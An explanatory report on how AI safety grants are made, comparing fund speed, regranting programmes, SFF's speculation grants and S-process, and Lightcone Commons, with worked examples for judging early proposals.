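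Reporting should also improve, because the quarterly reports will give total spending by subject and grant size and explain some representative grants. The totals will include private grants, even when the fund doesn't name the recipients.

One full-time employee doesn't provide much more time than the old arrangement. Six managers working five hours a week, as in the earlier example, supply 30 hours, and one person working full time supplies 40. Lundin also has to raise money and write reports, and he evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. If 878 people applied to the new fund in a year, it could easily end up with the same queue.

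EA Funds advertised for a second full-time grantmaker who would spend more than 80% of their time on grants. That search has closed, but Manifund still counted only one full-time staff member at the fund on 1 November. Manifund lists the fund's stated response time as six to eight weeks, longer than the old fund's median.

Public searches found no first quarterly report by 5 December, though the fund still has until the end of the month to publish it as promised. The lack of published grants is weaker evidence of delay, because on 1 November the EA Funds database listed no third-quarter grants from any of the organisation's funds. The new fund may have made grants that are not yet public.

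### BlueDot's rapid grants

BlueDot takes an average of five days to decide on a rapid grant. By 1 November it had given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants. Excluding career grants, it had made about 1,180 grants worth $3.5 million, or roughly $2,900 each. Almost all of these date from 2026, a rate of about 27 a week, compared with five a week at the Long-Term Future Fund in the year to March 2023.

The application form takes about 15 minutes to fill in. When BlueDot Impact expanded the programme and raised its limit to $10,000, it planned to hold a quick call with some applicants who wanted more than $5,000 and to decide on smaller requests without a call. The limit is now $20,000.

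BlueDot can move this fast partly because it has often had contact with applicants before they apply. Most of the first 77 grants went to people who had taken or helped to teach its courses, and the announcement of the larger programme invited applications from its own community. Staff also approached some people and suggested they apply for money for work they were already doing. Manifund now lists BlueDot as open to everyone, but staff have much less information about applicants they have never met.

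BlueDot takes longer to process larger grants, up to about four weeks for a seed grant. A person can start with $2,000 for computing and show the results when applying for $50,000. The small grant then helps BlueDot evaluate the larger application, and may be cheaper and more informative than several interviews.

Manifund doesn't report how many people applied for BlueDot's grants, so readers can't compare BlueDot's acceptance rate with those of other funds. Someone who makes 27 grants a week might be choosing from 30 or 300 applications.

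### A round held in public

The website grantmaking.ai tried to make an open fund more transparent. It published most of each application, leaving out sensitive details, and let anyone comment. Anton Makiievskyi provided $1 million for the first round, which offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project. The reviewers were Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research firm Arb Research; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and donor. The organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give out as grants.

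People who applied by 13 July could expect a decision by 28 July. Individuals didn't need a charity or company to receive the money, but they had to post public progress updates every quarter, according to Manifund (2026).

The 33 successful projects made up 6% of the applications and received about $30,300 each on average. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 projects had a reviewer's support but got no money. Funding them at the same average would have cost another $1.8 million. Other donors can look through these projects without asking applicants to reapply, and Lightcone Commons imports applications from the site. There are no figures on how many of the 58 have since found funding.

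One commenter on the launch worried that reviewers would follow the first few comments or be swayed by famous names. If three reviewers each make the right decision 70% of the time and judge independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them copy the first, all three appear to agree, but the group is right only 70% of the time.

The commenter suggested that reviewers record their views privately, then read the discussion and record any changes. This would also show whether public discussion improves decisions. An organiser replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for this round.

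Public applications may also put some people off. The Long-Term Future Fund's chair believed the fund got better opportunities once it stopped requiring every grant to be public. The two funds take opposite approaches, and neither has published a comparison showing which gets better projects.

Before the launch, the organisers wrote in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that they hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the first round went well. They published a retrospective on 14 August. According to Manifund's summary of it, they had "many ideas for the future" but needed time to settle their plans. By 1 November they had not announced a second round.

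### What speed gives up

A longer evaluation costs more relative to a small grant than to a large one. Suppose four people apply for every grant awarded, an evaluator's time costs $50 an hour, and the fund spends two extra hours on each application. This adds $400 to the cost of each grant. To justify that cost, the extra work has to improve the choice by about 13% for a $3,000 grant, but only about 1.3% for a $30,000 grant.

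BlueDot's quick decisions are therefore reasonable for a few hundred dollars of computing but harder to defend near the $20,000 limit, where two more hours per application would cost only 2% of the grant.

Short evaluations are most likely to hurt strangers with unusual ideas. Evaluators can decide quickly about someone they have worked with or who has a familiar degree. They may need several hours to understand an unknown person's new approach, and without that time the safe decision is to refuse. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a wider programme funded 42 of 654 applications, and that some good ideas missed out because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable supporting them.

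Quick rolling decisions also make it hard to compare proposals. In a funding round, a reviewer can compare two similar projects and choose the better one. An open fund that approves grants in five days may spend its money before the better proposal arrives. It can hold some money back, but then it has to reject projects it would otherwise have funded.

Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's delay produced none of these benefits. If managers spent about two hours on an application that took 29 days to answer, the application sat in a queue for nearly all of that time. The fund could have answered much sooner without shortening its evaluations if it had had enough people to start on each application when it arrived.

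## Delegating the decision to individuals and panels

A donor can avoid a long queue of applications by giving one trusted person a budget and letting them decide alone. These individuals can pay within days, and many of their grants are very small. Donors who don't trust any one person that much can use a panel, in which several evaluators rank the same applications and a formula turns their rankings into grants. Panels distribute far more money but have taken months.

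### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million. The latest cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, had 146 grants worth $2.0 million. About half were for $5,000 or less, such as $600 to present a poster at a conference in Tokyo. Ten grants of $50,000 or more made up about two-fifths of the cycle's total.

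A regrantor who likes a proposal on Manifund's website offers some or all of the money, usually with a public comment explaining why, and other regrantors can add to the offer. Manifund then approves the grant and handles the payment.

Regrantors also seek out projects. Neel Nanda asked Forethought, a group that studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, to post a proposal, and then gave it $200,000. Four other regrantors added $165,000. In 2023 Joel Becker found that Rob Long, an expert on whether AI could be conscious, wanted a desk and access to AI models for some experiments but wasn't sure he should ask anyone for them, so the idea would probably never have reached an open fund. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time, which Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs.

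The public comments can help other donors. When Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine Asterisk, he wrote that other funders had overlooked it and that he therefore saw no adverse selection, the problem behind the winner's curse. Other comments are less useful. Richard Ngo wrote only one sentence to explain a $100,000 grant to Apart Research, which helps people with technical skills publish their first safety research.

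Thirteen regrantors shared the 2025 budget. For 2026, Manifund offered donors a smaller and a larger version of the programme. With $2 million, 10 to 15 regrantors would start with $100,000 each, and those making exciting grants would get more. With $5 million, 15 people with a good record would start with $200,000 each and another 20 with $50,000 each. These budgets total $4 million, leaving up to $1 million for top-ups. Manifund also wants employees of AI companies, who have often been among its best regrantors, to pay part of their own budgets now that they can sell shares.

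### Why many small budgets might work

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. A part-time regrantor can start with the few good projects they already know about through work or friends, while a professional with $30 million to spend has used up their best ideas long before the last $100,000.

Suppose 20 people each know of one $50,000 project that does three times as much good per dollar as a grant at the funding bar, and the other projects they can find are only half as good as the bar. If each person has $100,000, their grants average 1.75 times the bar. If each has $500,000, the average falls to 0.75 times the bar, which is worse than the professional's last grants, which just meet it. The argument supports giving many people small budgets much more strongly than it supports giving a few people large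 ones.

It also compares one person's best ideas with another person's worst. A foundation could ask the same 20 people for tips and fund their favourite projects itself, but its staff would have to check 20 projects of $50,000 each, which is the kind of work large foundations avoid.

Manifund's larger plan relies partly on a different argument, that some people are much better at choosing grants than others. It would give three-quarters of the starting money to the 15 people with a good record, though they would be spending their second or third $100,000. Manifund's evidence that it can identify such people comes mainly from a list of its most successful grants.

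The regrantors' choices also suggest that they don't always rely on inside knowledge. Forethought and Lightcone Infrastructure, both well known, together received $500,000 in the latest cycle, a quarter of the total. Marius Hobbhahn gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what he had left, though he had meant to use his budget for individuals who study whether AI systems scheme against their users. Some regrantors said Lightcone struggled to get money from the usual sources, which was a reason to choose it, but a donor could have learned that without a regrantor's help.

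Another objection is that regrantors could fund harmful projects. When any one of several people can approve a grant, the most optimistic person decides. If all 13 regrantors independently judge a harmful project, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 49% chance that at least one will fund it. But needing only one approval also helps good projects that look strange. If each regrantor independently has only a 10% chance of seeing the merit of an odd but excellent idea, there is a 75% chance that at least one will fund it. A panel that required a majority would almost certainly reject it.

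### A larger fund with one decider

JueYan Zhang's AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund works in a similar way but with much more money. It has raised more than $30 million and made more than 150 grants since September 2023, or about one a week. Zhang can approve a grant without waiting for a round to close or a committee to meet, which suits the fund's purpose of filling urgent gaps.

Zhang's choices may be excellent, but donors have little independent evidence by which to judge them and mostly have to rely on what Zhang tells them and on the fund's reputation. By November, the fund's grants through Manifund's website came to only 7% to 11% of its estimated total for 2026. Manifund itemises only 9% of the fund's all-time giving in its own database.

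### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets about 40 people, whom it calls speculators, make fast grants alone, and then has a panel check their choices. A typical speculator's budget is $400,000 and the average is around $500,000, for a combined total of about $20 million (SFF, 2025). The programme began with $4 million, and Jaan Tallinn provided all the money.

Applicants use one form to apply for both a speculation grant and the next full round. A speculator can contact an applicant and approve a grant within a week, but there is no deadline for a decision. Speculators are expected to tell one another what they have funded so that two of them don't accidentally fund the same thing.

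When the next round ends, SFF subtracts the early grant from the amount the panel recommends. If a project has already received $50,000 and the panel recommends $120,000, the project gets another $70,000. If the panel recommends only $30,000, the project gets nothing more but keeps the $50,000. An early grant therefore can't reduce the total a project receives, except perhaps by damaging the project's reputation if the panel thinks the grant was a mistake.

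SFF then adjusts the speculator's budget according to how much the panel values the grant:

**New budget = old budget − grant + (assessed value × multiplier)**

The panel measures each grant's value against the best dollar that Tallinn grants in the round, which counts as $1. The multiplier is the same for every speculator. SFF calculates it by dividing the total that Tallinn has chosen to put back into speculators' budgets by the assessed value of all their grants.

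In SFF's example, a speculator called Alice has $200,000 and spends $50,000 on the Beta Institute. The panel decides that this $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 spent as effectively as the round's best dollar. If the multiplier is 3, Alice gets back $99,000 and her budget rises to $249,000. If the multiplier were 1.5, she would get back $49,500 and have almost as much as she started with. If the panel thought the grant was worthless, she would be left with $150,000.

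Alice also benefits from giving early, because SFF assesses her grant as the first $50,000 the Beta Institute received, and the first money a project gets usually does more good than later money. If Alice also serves on the panel, SFF leaves out her opinion when it assesses her grant.

This system gives good speculators more to spend without waiting years for results. But the reward depends on what a panel thinks a few months later, when most projects have little to show. Speculators who want a larger budget therefore have an incentive to fund projects that the next panel will like. If they fund an odd project, they could lose most of the money they spent on it, even if the project will look brilliant in five years. SFF allows speculators to ignore this incentive, but those who do will tend to have smaller budgets.

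An applicant who receives a speculation grant is also guaranteed consideration in the full round. More than 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds had one, though panel members can add applications without one. This filter saves the panel time, but even a project that needs no money for six months has to persuade a speculator to fund it now.

Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, around the deadline for that year's main round. The timing suggests that they made many of these grants at least partly to get applicants into that round. An applicant in a hurry would do better to apply well before the deadline and contact a speculator who knows the subject. About half of the speculators have agreed to publish their names, and a few give an email address.

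### How the S-process works

SFF's panels use a method called the S-process. According to SFF (2024), the S stands for "simulation", because participants can use software to see what grants would follow from their judgements before anyone commits money. The evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, each prepare a plan for spending any amount of money, rather than voting on applications. The funders decide how much of each plan to pay for.

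First, each evaluator estimates how the value of another dollar falls as a project gets more money. In this invented example, an evaluator compares two projects, and the best available dollar has a value of 1.

| Money given to the project | Value per dollar, project A | Value per dollar, project B |
|---|---|---|
| First $50,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Next $50,000 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Next $50,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

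The software always spends the next dollar where its value is highest. With $100,000, the evaluator would give each project $50,000. With $150,000, project A would still get $50,000 and project B would get $100,000, because B's second $50,000 is worth more than A's. With $200,000, each would get $100,000. The evaluator doesn't need to know the budget in advance.

Next, the funders do the same for evaluators. A funder might follow Alice's recommendations until her best projects are funded, then split the money between Alice and Bob, then add Carol. On Lightcone Commons, funders can also put projects directly into their own order.

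Finally, the software combines everyone's choices. If several funders or evaluators want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Each one stops contributing once the project has received enough that they would rather spend the money elsewhere.

Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), the platform's launch announcement, uses an example in which one funder would support a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. Suppose the first has $3 million to give and the second has $1 million.

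| Part of the grant | Funder with $3 million | Funder with $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000, shared 3 to 1 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Next $50,000, wanted only by the smaller funder | $0 | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$75,000** | **$75,000** |

The smaller funder has a quarter of the combined money but pays half the cost, because it wants the project to receive more than the larger funder does. If both had wanted the project to receive up to $150,000, the larger funder would have paid $112,500 and the smaller one $37,500.

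The evaluators usually plan how to spend much more money than is available. After its 2025 round, SFF published recommendations beyond what Tallinn had funded, hoping other donors would pay for them. A donor can use such a list to find projects that experienced people have examined and liked, though many of the organisations on it will want more than a small grant.

### Whether honesty is the best strategy

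The S-process removes one reason for funders to be dishonest. When two funders both support a project, the cost-sharing rule has both of them pay for it, so neither has to wait to see who pays first. But a funder can still sometimes spend less by being dishonest.

In the example, the larger funder could pretend to have no interest in the project, and the smaller one would then pay the full $150,000. The project would get as much as before, and the larger funder would have another $75,000 for other things. But the funders would again face the giver's dilemma, because the project would get nothing if both of them did this.

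The smaller funder could also hide its interest, let the larger one pay the first $100,000, and then send the last $50,000 privately after the round. The project would still get $150,000, and the smaller funder would save $25,000. Alternatively, the larger funder could declare only $1 million of its $3 million budget and give the rest elsewhere. The two would then split the first $100,000 equally, so the larger funder would pay $50,000 of it instead of $75,000.

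Several rules on Lightcone Commons make these tricks harder. If one funder changes its choices at the end of a round, the others can change theirs in response, and the round closes only when every funder has approved its final grants. A funder that suddenly drops a project it had praised would probably have to explain itself. Habryka can remove a funder if the changes keep repeating without settling. A funder that fails to pay within two months can't take part again.

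A funder that expects to return is therefore probably best off ranking honestly. This takes less effort than guessing what everyone else will do, and the other funders will remember being tricked. The temptation to rank dishonestly is greatest for a large funder that can predict what its smaller partners will do, especially if it doesn't plan to return.

Evaluators have an incentive to leave out a popular project, let others pay for it and save the money for personal favourites. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, a post that compares the method with a conventional foundation, points out that evaluators also compete for the funders' money, so they have a reason to recommend what funders already like and to spend time making it look good. The post also includes Habryka's reply that foundation staff have a similar problem. Because they share a reputation, they have good reason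 to present a united front to the donor, while evaluators with different views of the world will criticise one another's choices.

### What a temporary panel can't do

A foundation can follow a grantee for years, offer it money on the condition of a change of plans, promise it funding for next year, or make a grant in secret. An evaluator on a panel has far less influence, because nobody knows how much money that person will control next time, or whether they will still be on the panel.

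SFF's organisers thought the post exaggerated how much knowledge is lost between rounds. Three to six of the six to twelve recommenders have typically done the job before, and permanent staff and the speculators also remember past applicants.

Active grantmaking is harder to fit into a panel. Someone hired to evaluate applications for three months can't promise a would-be founder money for a project that doesn't exist yet. One commenter who does this kind of work in human genetics said that finding people and developing a single grant takes days at least, and often weeks or months. Without a reasonably firm budget, that effort can be wasted. Speculators can make such promises from their own budgets, but the commenter needed hundreds of thousands of dollars per project, so one or two grants could use up a typical speculator's budget.

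### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

The $63.13 million that SFF recommended across 115 grants in its main round may include a good deal of money for work outside AI safety. About $29 million of the $34 million in the 2025 round went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), and the rest went to biosecurity, fertility, longevity and other subjects.

SFF divided its twelve recommenders into three tracks. Every track received all the eligible applications, but two put special emphasis on freedom or fairness.

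| Track | Recommenders | Expected | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $10–20m | $13.5m |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4m | $31.2m |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4m | $8.0m |
| "Synthetic Mean Recommender" | None | No estimate | $10.4m |

The last row presumably comes from averaging the human recommenders' valuations. The Freedom Track's three recommenders directed almost half the money, about $10 million each, while the six on the Main Track directed just over $2 million each. Funders don't decide how much to give each recommender until the end, so neither applicants nor recommenders could have planned around this result.

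There were about 200 applications, up from about 120 in 2025, but the number of recommenders did not change. SFF told the recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, an average of nine minutes per application. The organisers asked them to skim every proposal but form opinions on only 50. If the skimming took an hour, as planned, they had 29 hours left for those 50, or about 35 minutes each, including time in meetings.

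If the twelve recommenders each worked 30 hours, they would have directed about $175,000 per hour of work, ten times the rate for the Coefficient Giving grantmaker in the earlier example. At 60 hours each, the rate would still have been $88,000. Speculators had already looked at most of the applications, which gave the panel a starting point. Still, a few more hours on each grant would have cost very little compared with the average grant of about $550,000.

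### A recommender's complaints

In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the Main Track recommenders, whom commenters call Zach, criticised the process while the round was still under way. He wrote that the required work took much more than 30 hours and that the software made applications hard to read and compare. Another recommender from the same round agreed with all of his criticisms. The organisers corrected several of Zach's points in the comments.

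| Complaint | Organisers' reply |
|---|---|
| Software bugs at first made it impossible to skim all the applications | The bug affected three applications, and staff fixed it within a day of hearing about it |
| The software regularly deleted recommenders' changes | The edit log showed that one of Zach's notes had reverted to an older version and three had lost text |
| AI-generated project names were confusing or wrong | Staff chose the names by hand |
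| Every recommender had to evaluate every application | Recommenders divided up the detailed work |
| Applicants had to write a second application to explain why their need was urgent | It was part of the same form, and the question about urgency was optional |

These replies make the process sound less chaotic, but they don't answer the criticisms that matter most for the grants. Zach had seen recommenders enter values that didn't reflect their views, and the software will calculate the wrong grants if evaluators misunderstand what they are entering. One experienced recommender's figures implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million well. When Zach objected, the recommender changed some of the figures. Someone who thought they might be that recommender replied that the figures had made more sense in context.

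Matching pledges made this harder. Applicants could ask SFF to match money they raised elsewhere, and recommenders had to estimate the value of matching separately. Zach believed most recommenders didn't understand how matching worked and several had left the settings at their defaults. He also thought they paid too little attention to how long a group's savings would last and whether Good Ventures would fund the group instead.

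Zach thought the form was long enough to put off promising applicants, and he did not read any application in full. The organisers feared that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, which would compete for the same limited attention. A commenter used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, where an application can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's form fairly easy.

Zach still thought SFF was much better than nothing, and *SFF is very suboptimal* isn't an argument for closing it. He guessed that its grants did more than half as much good as a better process would have done with the same money. If the true figure were 60%, a better process could have done as much good with about $38 million as SFF did with $63 million. But Zach wrote before the funders had made their decisions, so his estimate relied partly on past rounds.

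### Delays and disputed grants

Applicants waited just over five months for a decision. SFF had planned most of that wait, having always expected to announce its recommendations in September. But Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the fund, said on 9 September that problems with the process had also delayed decisions, confused people and caused a backlash from some evaluators.

A late attempt to limit funding for advocacy caused some confusion. Zach said the changing rules wasted evaluators' time and left applicants unsure whether they were eligible. The company also asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on disputed grants, and at first wrongly told evaluators that the panel could veto those grants. The results changed after they were announced. By mid-October the total was about $1.4 million lower than the figure published two weeks earlier, and SFF had publicly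 withdrawn one recommendation.

A recommender's support doesn't guarantee that an applicant will get money. Even if the formula results in a recommended grant, the funders or the company that handles the payments can refuse to make it. A small project therefore has reason to keep applying elsewhere until the money arrives.

### What Lightcone Commons changes

Lightcone Commons keeps the S-process but removes many of the requirements that recommenders complained about. Evaluators don't have to read every application or attend meetings, and can stick to subjects they know. Staff screen the applications first, giving them star ratings and sorting them by subject. One commenter asked whether these ratings would influence which projects evaluators read. They probably will, since an evaluator with hundreds of applications has to choose which to read first.

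Applicants answer three questions (what they are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved) and add some practical details. They can edit their answers after submitting. They don't need a speculation grant first. Evaluators treat a matching pledge like any other evidence about whether a project is worth funding, and they can also recommend people who haven't applied.

Donors who delegate more need less time. Habryka suggests two to three hours for donors who bring their own evaluator, about ten hours for those who need to choose one, and about 50 hours for those who want to choose projects directly. For a donor who gives $100,000 and values their time at $50 an hour, ten hours cost 0.5% of the gift and 50 hours cost 2.5%. The platform's 5% fee, which includes payment for the evaluators, is more than either.

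Habryka expects evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours when they start and 20 to 30 hours in each later round. This estimate is more realistic than SFF's single allowance of 30 hours. Permanent evaluators can reuse earlier work and should find it easier to follow a project from one round to the next.

For urgent projects, funders can give individuals a budget to make grants immediately. These direct grantors get their money back if the next funding round supports the same project. Suppose a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the round later allocates it $40,000. The first $10,000 repays the grantor and the project gets the other $30,000. If the round gives the project nothing, the grantor loses the $10,000, though funders can choose to repay part of it if the project came close to getting funded. Funders can also enlarge the budgets of grantors who chose especially well.

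A grantor can use this system to insure a project against rejection. A researcher who needs $10,000 to start in October can begin at once, and the grantor takes the risk that the panel won't like the work in December. Lightspeed Grants, a forerunner from 2023, used a similar system to answer urgent requests before its round ended. Lightcone Commons limited direct grants in its first round, but Habryka hopes that eventually most successful applicants will get some money within one to two weeks.

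### The first round's results

Lightcone Commons has published a report on its first round, which was expected to total about $45 million, roughly twice the estimate at launch. In a post of 10 November, also titled *Lightcone Commons* (2026), one evaluator says the published headline numbers were wrong because they left out grants the platform had kept private.

That evaluator's recommendations directed about $5 million. Policy work got 53% of it, projects to improve public knowledge and reasoning got 26%, advocacy got 17%, and AI safety research got 4%. The evaluator was unsure what good safety research looks like and worried that some of it helps AI companies build their products. Other evaluators may have chosen very differently, so these percentages don't describe the whole round.

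Sharing costs made the money go further. The evaluator had $5 million, but the projects funded from the top of their list totaled $11.2 million. Much of the difference came from other people who wanted to fund the same projects, and some came from funders' vetoes. The platform's rules don't let one funder stop another from making a grant, so these funders were presumably refusing to spend their own money.

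Few of the evaluator's public choices were small speculative grants. The largest choice was $1.24 million for a proposed venue on the US East Coast where people who work on AI safety could meet people in politics. The smallest was $50,000 to help one person start a service that speeds up the work of safety organisations. The evaluator hoped those organisations would pay for the service themselves in future.

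The evaluator was surprised to direct so much money and said they would have spent more time on the work if they had known. Someone told them the amount was probably high because their list was unusually different from the others. Funders may have valued a fresh view, but an evaluator can therefore attract millions of dollars by disagreeing with the rest, whether or not they have studied the projects more carefully. Telling evaluators halfway through a round roughly how much money they are likely to direct would let them decide how much more work to do.

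The second round is due to close in mid-December. Lightcone Commons now aims to hold a round every month, which Habryka expects would cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

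## Judging an early or unconventional proposal

A faster decision helps only if the funder can tell a good idea from a bad one. This is hard for early AI safety work because most of the evidence they normally use doesn't exist yet.

### Why the usual evidence is missing

A first-time applicant has no results to show, and the proposed project may take years to produce any. Even then, nobody can observe whether it prevented a disaster. By contrast, a charity that gives out mosquito nets can count malaria cases in the villages where it works and change its methods if the number doesn't fall.

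Researchers also disagree about what qualifies as progress in alignment. Citations are easy to count, but a paper can be cited hundreds of times without making any AI system safer. At a 2025 conference session on comparing AI safety charities, people spent an hour debating which citations matter and how to weigh them against press coverage.

Some research is so unusual that hardly anyone can assess it. The Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 towards two years of Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research on alignment. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the grant, had read little of the central work and couldn't find anyone to explain it to him simply, so he relied on good references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions.

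A grantmaker may also support a proposal that they understand but think is probably a dead end. In 2019 Alexander Turner, a PhD student, asked the same fund for money to study how to stop AI systems from having large unintended effects on their surroundings. Habryka doubted that this would help with the central problems of alignment, and several researchers he spoke to agreed. But he recommended the grant because others whose judgement he trusted were excited about it and he admired Turner's approach to the work.

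### From the proposal to a decision

Suppose a software engineer with no published research asks for $40,000 to spend six months testing a way to detect when a language model is withholding information. A reviewer could draw on Coefficient Giving's published criteria for AI policy grants and consider how the work is supposed to help, the applicant's record and judgement, their awareness of risks, and the project's cost and scale.

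The donor should start by writing down how the work would reduce risk. To reduce risk, the engineer's method would have to work on small models and then on the most powerful ones. An AI company would then have to use it, find a dangerous model that its other tests had missed, and act on the finding. The donor should not copy the applicant's version of these steps, because the applicant will probably say little about the doubtful ones.

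Donors should spend most of their checking on the step in that chain they are least sure of. Habryka once considered a request to give a novel about scientific thinking to students at mathematics olympiads. He asked how the book affects its readers, whether these were the right readers, and whether the team could deliver it. He was fairly confident about the book and the students but didn't know the team. He was satisfied because the organisers were working with two groups that had done similar projects well.

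The most doubtful step in the engineer's plan may be getting a company to use the result. If AI companies already have a tool that does the same job, a successful experiment will change nothing. The donor would learn more from a short conversation with someone who builds such tools than from rereading the experimental design.

Past work is usually better evidence about an applicant than a well-written plan. Someone with no papers may still have written useful code or repeated a published experiment. Linchuan Zhang recommended $200,000 for the three founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting site, mainly because they were strong engineers who worked well together. Early users praised the site, and the team was adding features much faster than its competitors. This was enough for Zhang to support the grant without first deciding whether play-money prediction markets were a good idea.

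Referees tend to be kind, so the donor should ask them about specific events, such as what the applicant has finished without supervision and when the applicant last dropped an idea because the evidence was against it. The donor should also ask whether the referee would pay the applicant out of their own budget.

The donor can then ask what the engineer could find out in two weeks for a few hundred dollars. The engineer could train a small model to keep a secret, and check whether the method finds the secret more often than asking the model does. The donor and the engineer should agree beforehand what each result would mean. If the engineer would carry on after a failure, on the grounds that small models are too different from large ones, the test isn't worth running.

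The Long-Term Future Fund often set the size of a grant by starting from about 70% of what the person could earn in industry. The engineer's $40,000 for six months is $80,000 a year, or 70% of a salary of about $114,000. Habryka reasoned that very low pay drives talented people into industry, while full industry pay attracts people who mainly want a salary with little supervision. He also thought self-employed people generally need 20–40% more than employees to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes.

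A donor can also pay part of the money now and the rest later. Metaculus, another forecasting site, asked the fund for $150,000. Habryka recommended only part of it because nobody was working on the site full-time, but said he could imagine supporting the full amount if Metaculus found the right person. For research, the second payment should depend on something the applicant controls, such as running the test and publishing the result whether or not the method works. If it depends on success, the applicant has a reason to choose an easier question.

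The donor should stop investigating once further answers are unlikely to change the decision. In 2019 Habryka felt least sure about a $10,000 grant to someone who wanted to study AI safety before starting a PhD. With slightly more time he would have talked to the applicant again, but the grant was small and unlikely to do serious harm, so he recommended it anyway. For the engineer's $40,000, three or four hours should be enough to look at past work, call two referees and talk to the applicant, but a project that could do harm needs longer.

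### An estimate for the $40,000 grant

Suppose the donor thinks a large success would do as much good as $4 million spent at the funding bar. Suppose also, for simplicity, that anything less is worth nothing and that nobody else would pay for the work. The donor guesses that the method has a 10% chance of working on powerful models and that, if it works, companies have a 20% chance of adopting it. That gives a 2% chance of a large success and an expected value of $80,000, twice the cost.

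| Chance of a large success | Expected value | Value per dollar, compared with the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $20,000 | 0.5 |
| 1% | $40,000 | 1 |
| 2% | $80,000 | 2 |
| 5% | $200,000 | 5 |

This is an excellent grant if the chance of success is 5%, but the donor should refuse it if the chance is 0.5%. Few people can tell those chances apart when nobody has done the work before. Their estimates improve slowly with experience, since 20 failures in a row are quite possible at either rate.

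The $4 million estimate is just as uncertain. If a success is worth anywhere from $1 million to $10 million, the expected value of the grant could be anywhere from $5,000 to $500,000.

The calculation is more useful when done backwards, to find the chance of success at which the grant breaks even. If a success is worth $4 million, that chance is 1%. If there is a 20% chance that companies will adopt a working method, the method needs only a 5% chance of working. If the chance of adoption is 2%, it needs a 50% chance of working, and a newcomer's first experiment rarely deserves that much confidence. The donor therefore has good reason to ask a company about adoption before spending more time on the science.

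Grantmakers rarely do a calculation like this for every proposal. Caleb Parikh guessed that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers made explicit estimates for 5–20% of grants. Habryka made them for whole types of grant, such as stipends for independent researchers, and then used rough rules for individual cases.

Zhang more often compared grants directly. If a grant cost four times as much as one that only just deserved funding, Zhang would ask whether it was better than four of the cheaper grants. In the engineer's case, the donor would ask whether they would rather have this project or four $10,000 projects that they were barely willing to support. The answer is still a guess, but the donor has to think about what else the money could buy.

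### Paying for information first

A small grant can be worth making even when the work is unlikely to be useful in itself, because the result can improve a larger decision. Suppose a new team wants $400,000 for two years. If 10% of proposals like this are worth $3 million and the rest are worth nothing, the donor would get $300,000 of value on average and should refuse.

But the team could first run a $40,000 pilot, and the donor could pay the $400,000 only if the pilot looked promising. The table compares two pilots, one that is fairly good at separating good projects from bad ones and one that isn't.

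| | Informative pilot | Weak pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects that look promising afterwards | 80% | 60% |
| Bad projects that look promising afterwards | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that the donor makes the larger grant | 26% | 42% |
| Chance that a promising project is good | 31% | 14% |
| Average gain from the larger grant | $136,000 | $12,000 |
| **Average gain after paying for the pilot** | **$96,000** | **−$28,000** |

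The informative pilot makes it worth funding a proposal that the donor should otherwise refuse. The weak pilot costs more than its information is worth, and the information from any pilot is worthless if the donor would make the same decision about the larger grant whatever the result.

A private donor who can't afford $400,000 gets this benefit only if a larger funder sees and trusts the pilot's result. The donor should ask that funder what it would want to see before paying for the pilot.

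Turner's grants followed a similar path. After the first one in 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund made three more of about $30,000 each between 2020 and 2022, then approved $220,000 for a year of research in 2023. Habryka still wasn't excited about Turner's research directions, but the work had produced more insight than he expected. He thought it was especially important to reward research that showed he had been at least partly wrong.

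Splitting a grant into steps also has drawbacks. Few people will leave a job for six weeks' pay, and the team may lose members while it waits for the second decision.

### How well experts judge proposals in other fields

Public science agencies face the same problem on a much larger scale, and researchers have studied how well the agencies' reviewers handle it. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of applications to four Norwegian funders and analysed about two-thirds of them. They measured reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications.

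The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, so more than 70% of the variation in scores came from something other than differences between the applications, such as which reviewer read them. Averaging the three to five reviews that a typical application received raised reliability to 0.50–0.65. Funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

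Choosing reviewers with more expertise may not reduce disagreement. Reviewers selected for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than others, perhaps because experts notice more to disagree about. Reviewers who had to examine applications in more depth disagreed only 6% less.

Independent opinions help more. At the largest of the four funders, a single review had a reliability of 0.23, and a standard formula gives 0.47 for the average of three. A donor with three hours for a review may therefore do better to get one-hour opinions from three people than to spend all three hours reviewing alone.

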